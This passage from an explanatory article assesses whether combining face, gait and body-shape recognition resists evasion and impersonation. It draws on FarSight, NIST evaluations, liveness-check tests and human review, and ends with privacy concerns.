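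FarSight's own tests suggest that adjusting the weights helps less than the example implies. Liu and colleagues compared quality-guided fusion with a simpler combination of scores on an earlier version of the test. Quality-guided fusion raised the share of genuine pairs that the system accepted from 77.8% to 81.0% when faces were visible, but only from 56.1% to 56.6% when faces were hidden or unusable.

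### FarSight's results

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the BRIAR programme to develop long-range recognition. Its recordings were taken from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones up to 400 metres high. FarSight's main test used 1,619 tracks of 424 people, recorded from far away or from above, and galleries of about 880 people each.

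The table gives results in per cent. "Verification" is the share of pairs from the same person accepted at a threshold that also accepts 0.1% of pairs from different people. "Top 20" is the share of searches that rank the right person among the 20 best matches. "Missed" is the share of people on a watch list whom the system fails to report when 1% of searches for people not on the list cause a false alarm. In the "hidden" columns, the face was covered, too small or otherwise unusable.

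| Signal | Verification, face visible | Verification, face hidden | Top 20, face visible | Top 20, face hidden | Missed, face visible | Missed, face hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4 | 30.7 | 80.0 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| Gait | 66.3 | 61.2 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 75.9 | 78.3 |
| Body shape | 55.4 | 47.8 | 82.9 | 79.1 | 83.1 | 86.6 |
| All three | 83.1 | 65.0 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 44.9 | 69.3 |

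Combining the signals worked better than using any single signal in every column, but with the face hidden it was barely better than gait alone at verification and at placing the right person in the top 20. A version trained only on public data showed a similar advantage in a test of 109 people with visible faces. Its verification rate was 78.0% with all three signals and 59.8% with the face alone.

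Hiding the face affects a live watch list much more than an investigator's search. For an investigator who is willing to look through 20 candidates, it makes little difference, because the right person is still among them 91.0% of the time. On a live watch list, the share of listed people the system finds drops from 55.1% to 30.7%, a loss of almost half of the correct alerts. Gait is useful for narrowing a search but is seldom distinctive enough to justify an alert by itself.

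These figures are for hidden faces. A successful adversarial perturbation could do more damage, because it gives the system wrong information rather than just little information. The clips with hidden faces may also have been harder in other ways, since recognition by gait and body shape was also slightly worse on them.

FarSight could compare gaits only because its galleries contained video of the people it had to identify. A police watch list compiled from custody photographs has no recorded gaits, so adding gait recognition to the cameras wouldn't help until someone had filmed the people on the list walking.

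FarSight is one of several such systems. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) evaluated five systems that match people on whatever features are available, using video taken from up to 500 metres away.

#### The NIST comparison

Liu and colleagues also report a comparison from NIST's Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE), in which the gallery held one frontal photograph of each person. With false alarms in 1% of searches, FarSight missed 32% of people, two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%, and another research system 54%.

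The team presents this as independent confirmation of FarSight, but it is poor evidence that combining signals helps. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), a presentation by the agency's researchers, places gait, body recognition, clothing and deliberate evasion outside the scope of the test. A single frontal photograph also contains no gait to compare. The 32% therefore probably reflects FarSight's face recognition much more than its use of several signals.

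It's also unclear whether the systems were tested under the same conditions. The presentation's list of 11 developers doesn't include FarSight's. Participants in FIVE had to run their software on one processor core without a graphics card, but FarSight normally uses graphics cards.

### Weak signals and shared failures

Adding a signal can make a system worse. In the first version of FarSight, gait and body shape each missed more than 96% of people on the watch list. With faces visible, the face alone missed 69.7%, but all three signals together missed 79.2%. Better gait and body networks and a better way of combining the scores later made the three signals together more accurate than the face alone.

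Even with good signals, the rule for combining them can favour one kind of attacker. Suppose each of three signals misses the right person 20% of the time and accepts a wrong person 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table gives the error rates in per cent. "One signal defeated" means that an attacker makes one signal fail every time, so that it either never matches the right person or always matches the wrong one.

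| Signals that must match | Right person missed | Right person missed, one signal defeated | Wrong person accepted | Wrong person accepted, one signal defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| Any two | 10.4 | 36 | 0.03 | 2 |
| All three | 48.8 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

When a system uses three signals, an attacker who defeats one weak signal can impersonate someone if any single match is enough, or avoid recognition if all three must match. Requiring two matches avoids both extremes, but defeating one signal still more than triples the chance that the system fails to recognize the right person.

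A weighted sum can have the same problem. With weights of 0.5 for the face and 0.25 each for gait and body, an impersonator who scores 0.95 on the face and 0.2 on each of the others gets a total of 0.575, above the threshold. With the weights that count the face less, the total is 0.35 and the attempt fails. But if the face looks sharp, there is no obvious reason for the system to use those weights.

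Real signals also tend to fail together, because distance, darkness, air turbulence and a steep camera angle can each degrade face, gait and body shape at once. *GaitFace* (2026), a set of recordings for testing long-range identification, reports that face recognition got worse at distances of up to 100 metres and from high cameras, although optical zoom kept accuracy high. Gait recognition did worse when the viewpoint or clothes changed or when people carried things. All three signals also depend on software that first finds the person in the picture, so if that software fails, all three are lost.

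FarSight's figures give a rough idea of how much the signals' misses overlap. With faces visible, the three signals missed 33.6%, 33.7% and 44.6% of genuine pairs. If those misses were independent, all three would miss the same pair only about 5% of the time. The fused system missed 16.9%. Part of the difference comes from limiting false matches, but some of it probably comes from recordings in which every signal was poor.

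Many deployed systems use only one body signal. A phone usually unlocks with a face alone, and a watch list of photographs can only be used to compare faces. *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all* (Burt, 2026) reports that the US border agency and UK airports are expanding face recognition. Border checks also involve travel documents, but a successful impersonation would still defeat the check that the document belongs to the traveller.

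Systems rely on the face partly because it often works well enough. Between 2015 and 2024, the best miss rate in NIST's video tests fell from 24% to 3% in a sports arena and from 35% to 5% in an airport concourse, with the same number of false matches. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was still possible at 300 metres in strong turbulence, but that accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

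### Liveness and depth checks

A face recognition system may also check whether a real, undisguised face is in front of the camera. Showing the camera a photograph, mask or other object to defeat the system is called a presentation attack. Passive checks examine an ordinary picture or video, while active checks require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices add sensors that measure depth or record near-infrared light, which can help distinguish a flat photograph from a head.

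Liveness checks test whether a live person is in front of the camera, while face recognition tests who that person is. A perturbation that moves a face's embedding towards another person's does not necessarily make a photograph look alive, so an attack that works on an image file may fail at a real checkpoint. But a person wearing patterned glasses is alive and three-dimensional, so a liveness check alone provides no basis for rejecting them. Detecting the glasses is a separate, harder task because many people wear glasses for ordinary reasons.

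Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 presentation attacks of nine types. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the best program for each type missed when it was allowed to flag 1% of genuine pictures. NIST uses "evasion" for what face recognition researchers call dodging. NIST did not disclose the types that most programs detected poorly.

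| Attack | Missed, impersonation task | Missed, evasion task |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0 | 0.9 |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary protective mask | Not tested | 0 |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13 | 62 |

The results for protective masks show that software can reliably detect when someone has covered part of their face. A system that combines several signals could use this check to give the face less weight. The results for type 4 show that other disguises are much harder to detect.

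An operator would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the best program differed from one attack to another. Stricter settings also inconvenience genuine users. To catch 99% of the type 4 attacks in the evasion task, the best program for this had to flag 19.1% of genuine pictures. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate programs beat the best single program on every type of impersonation and most types of evasion.

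The test didn't cover depth sensors, infrared light or active checks, and its pictures showed cooperative people facing a fixed camera. Its results therefore apply more to enrolling for a bank account by phone than to people walking past a surveillance camera.

More recent government tests have also produced mixed results. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of six active and 12 passive systems missed no attacks, but performance varied widely between products. In an earlier test, both kinds of system could be effective but rejected too many genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

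#### A test of a whole face recognition system

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked a system that checked for spoofing and picture quality before comparing faces. They report that their physical impersonation attack passed every stage in 88% of attempts. It passed the spoofing check more than 96% of the time, so the later stages stopped few of the remaining attempts.

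The result shows that several checks don't necessarily provide independent kinds of evidence. All the stages examined the same picture of a face. A gait camera, a depth sensor or a guard would have added information that wasn't in the picture. The attack relied on answers from the system, so it doesn't show how often a perturbation computed only on surrogates would pass.

This attack targeted a face system, not one that combines face, gait and body shape. The FarSight tests didn't include deliberate attacks and NIST's video test excluded evasion, so they can't show how well combining these signals resists an attacker.

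### Human review

A human reviewer looks at the picture instead of an embedding, and may use details that the model ignores. NIST's *Measuring the Decisions of Human Facial Forensic Examiners* describes experts who can match the crevices of an ear to those in a grainy photograph, and a perturbation on someone's forehead or glasses doesn't change the ear.

In 2018, NIST and three universities published a study in which 184 people and four algorithms compared 20 difficult pairs of faces. The 87 trained examiners did significantly better than the 84 people without training, and the best algorithms did about as well as the examiners. One examiner working with the best algorithm was more accurate than two working together. This suggests that people and algorithms make different mistakes, so a picture that misleads an algorithm won't necessarily mislead an examiner. But the study used ordinary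 photographs and algorithms from 2015 to 2017, so it doesn't measure how well people correct a modern system under attack.

Human review protects better against impersonation than against dodging. If a system wrongly matches someone to a person on a watch list, a guard can compare the two faces and reject the match. If the system misses someone on the list, it raises no alert, so the guard has nothing to review. An investigator may still recognise the person later from the recording, but by then they may have left.

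Not every system has a human reviewer, and NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists human review as one way that uses of face recognition differ. Where there is a reviewer, false alarms can take up most of their time. Suppose 10,000 people who aren't on a watch list walk past a camera, along with ten who are. With FarSight's rates for visible faces, the system would raise about 100 false alerts and find five or six of the ten people. About 95% of the alerts would be wrong, and a guard who has just dismissed 20 false alerts may dismiss a correct one too.

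### Suspicion, errors and privacy

A guard who notices strange glasses or a patterned forehead can ask the person to remove them. Tracking software should also be able to follow a distinctive jacket from camera to camera more easily than a plain one.

Many access-control points are unattended, so an attacker there has to mislead only the machine, and it matters less if the attack is conspicuous. Cao and colleagues surveyed people who work in the face recognition industry and found that they considered visible but easy attacks more dangerous than sophisticated, invisible ones.

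Clothing that confuses cameras appeals to people partly because face recognition is spreading. In *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, Yaacov (2026) reports that British police plan to install permanent face recognition cameras on Oxford Street in London, and that about 60% of respondents in one poll saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance society.

A system that collects more signals to resist these attacks also collects them from people who aren't attacking it. FarSight's three embeddings contain 10,752 numbers per person, 21 times as many as the face embedding alone. Enrolling someone's gait requires video of them walking, and a person who covers their face for privacy can't easily hide their gait or build. *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes gait recognition as an extra signal for when a face is blurred, hidden or too small. Wi-Fi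 identification would intrude further on privacy, because people might not know they were being observed.

An operator can act on a wrong match even when a system uses several signals. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches. Yaacov also cites studies in which some systems misidentified Black and Asian people more often than white people. A system that combines signals can inherit these differences if it gives the face a high weight, and gait or body shape may add others.

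Rules for public cameras may not anticipate any of this. *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* (Liang, 2026) reports that live face recognition and AI video analysis have outgrown a 2011 Scottish framework for security cameras.
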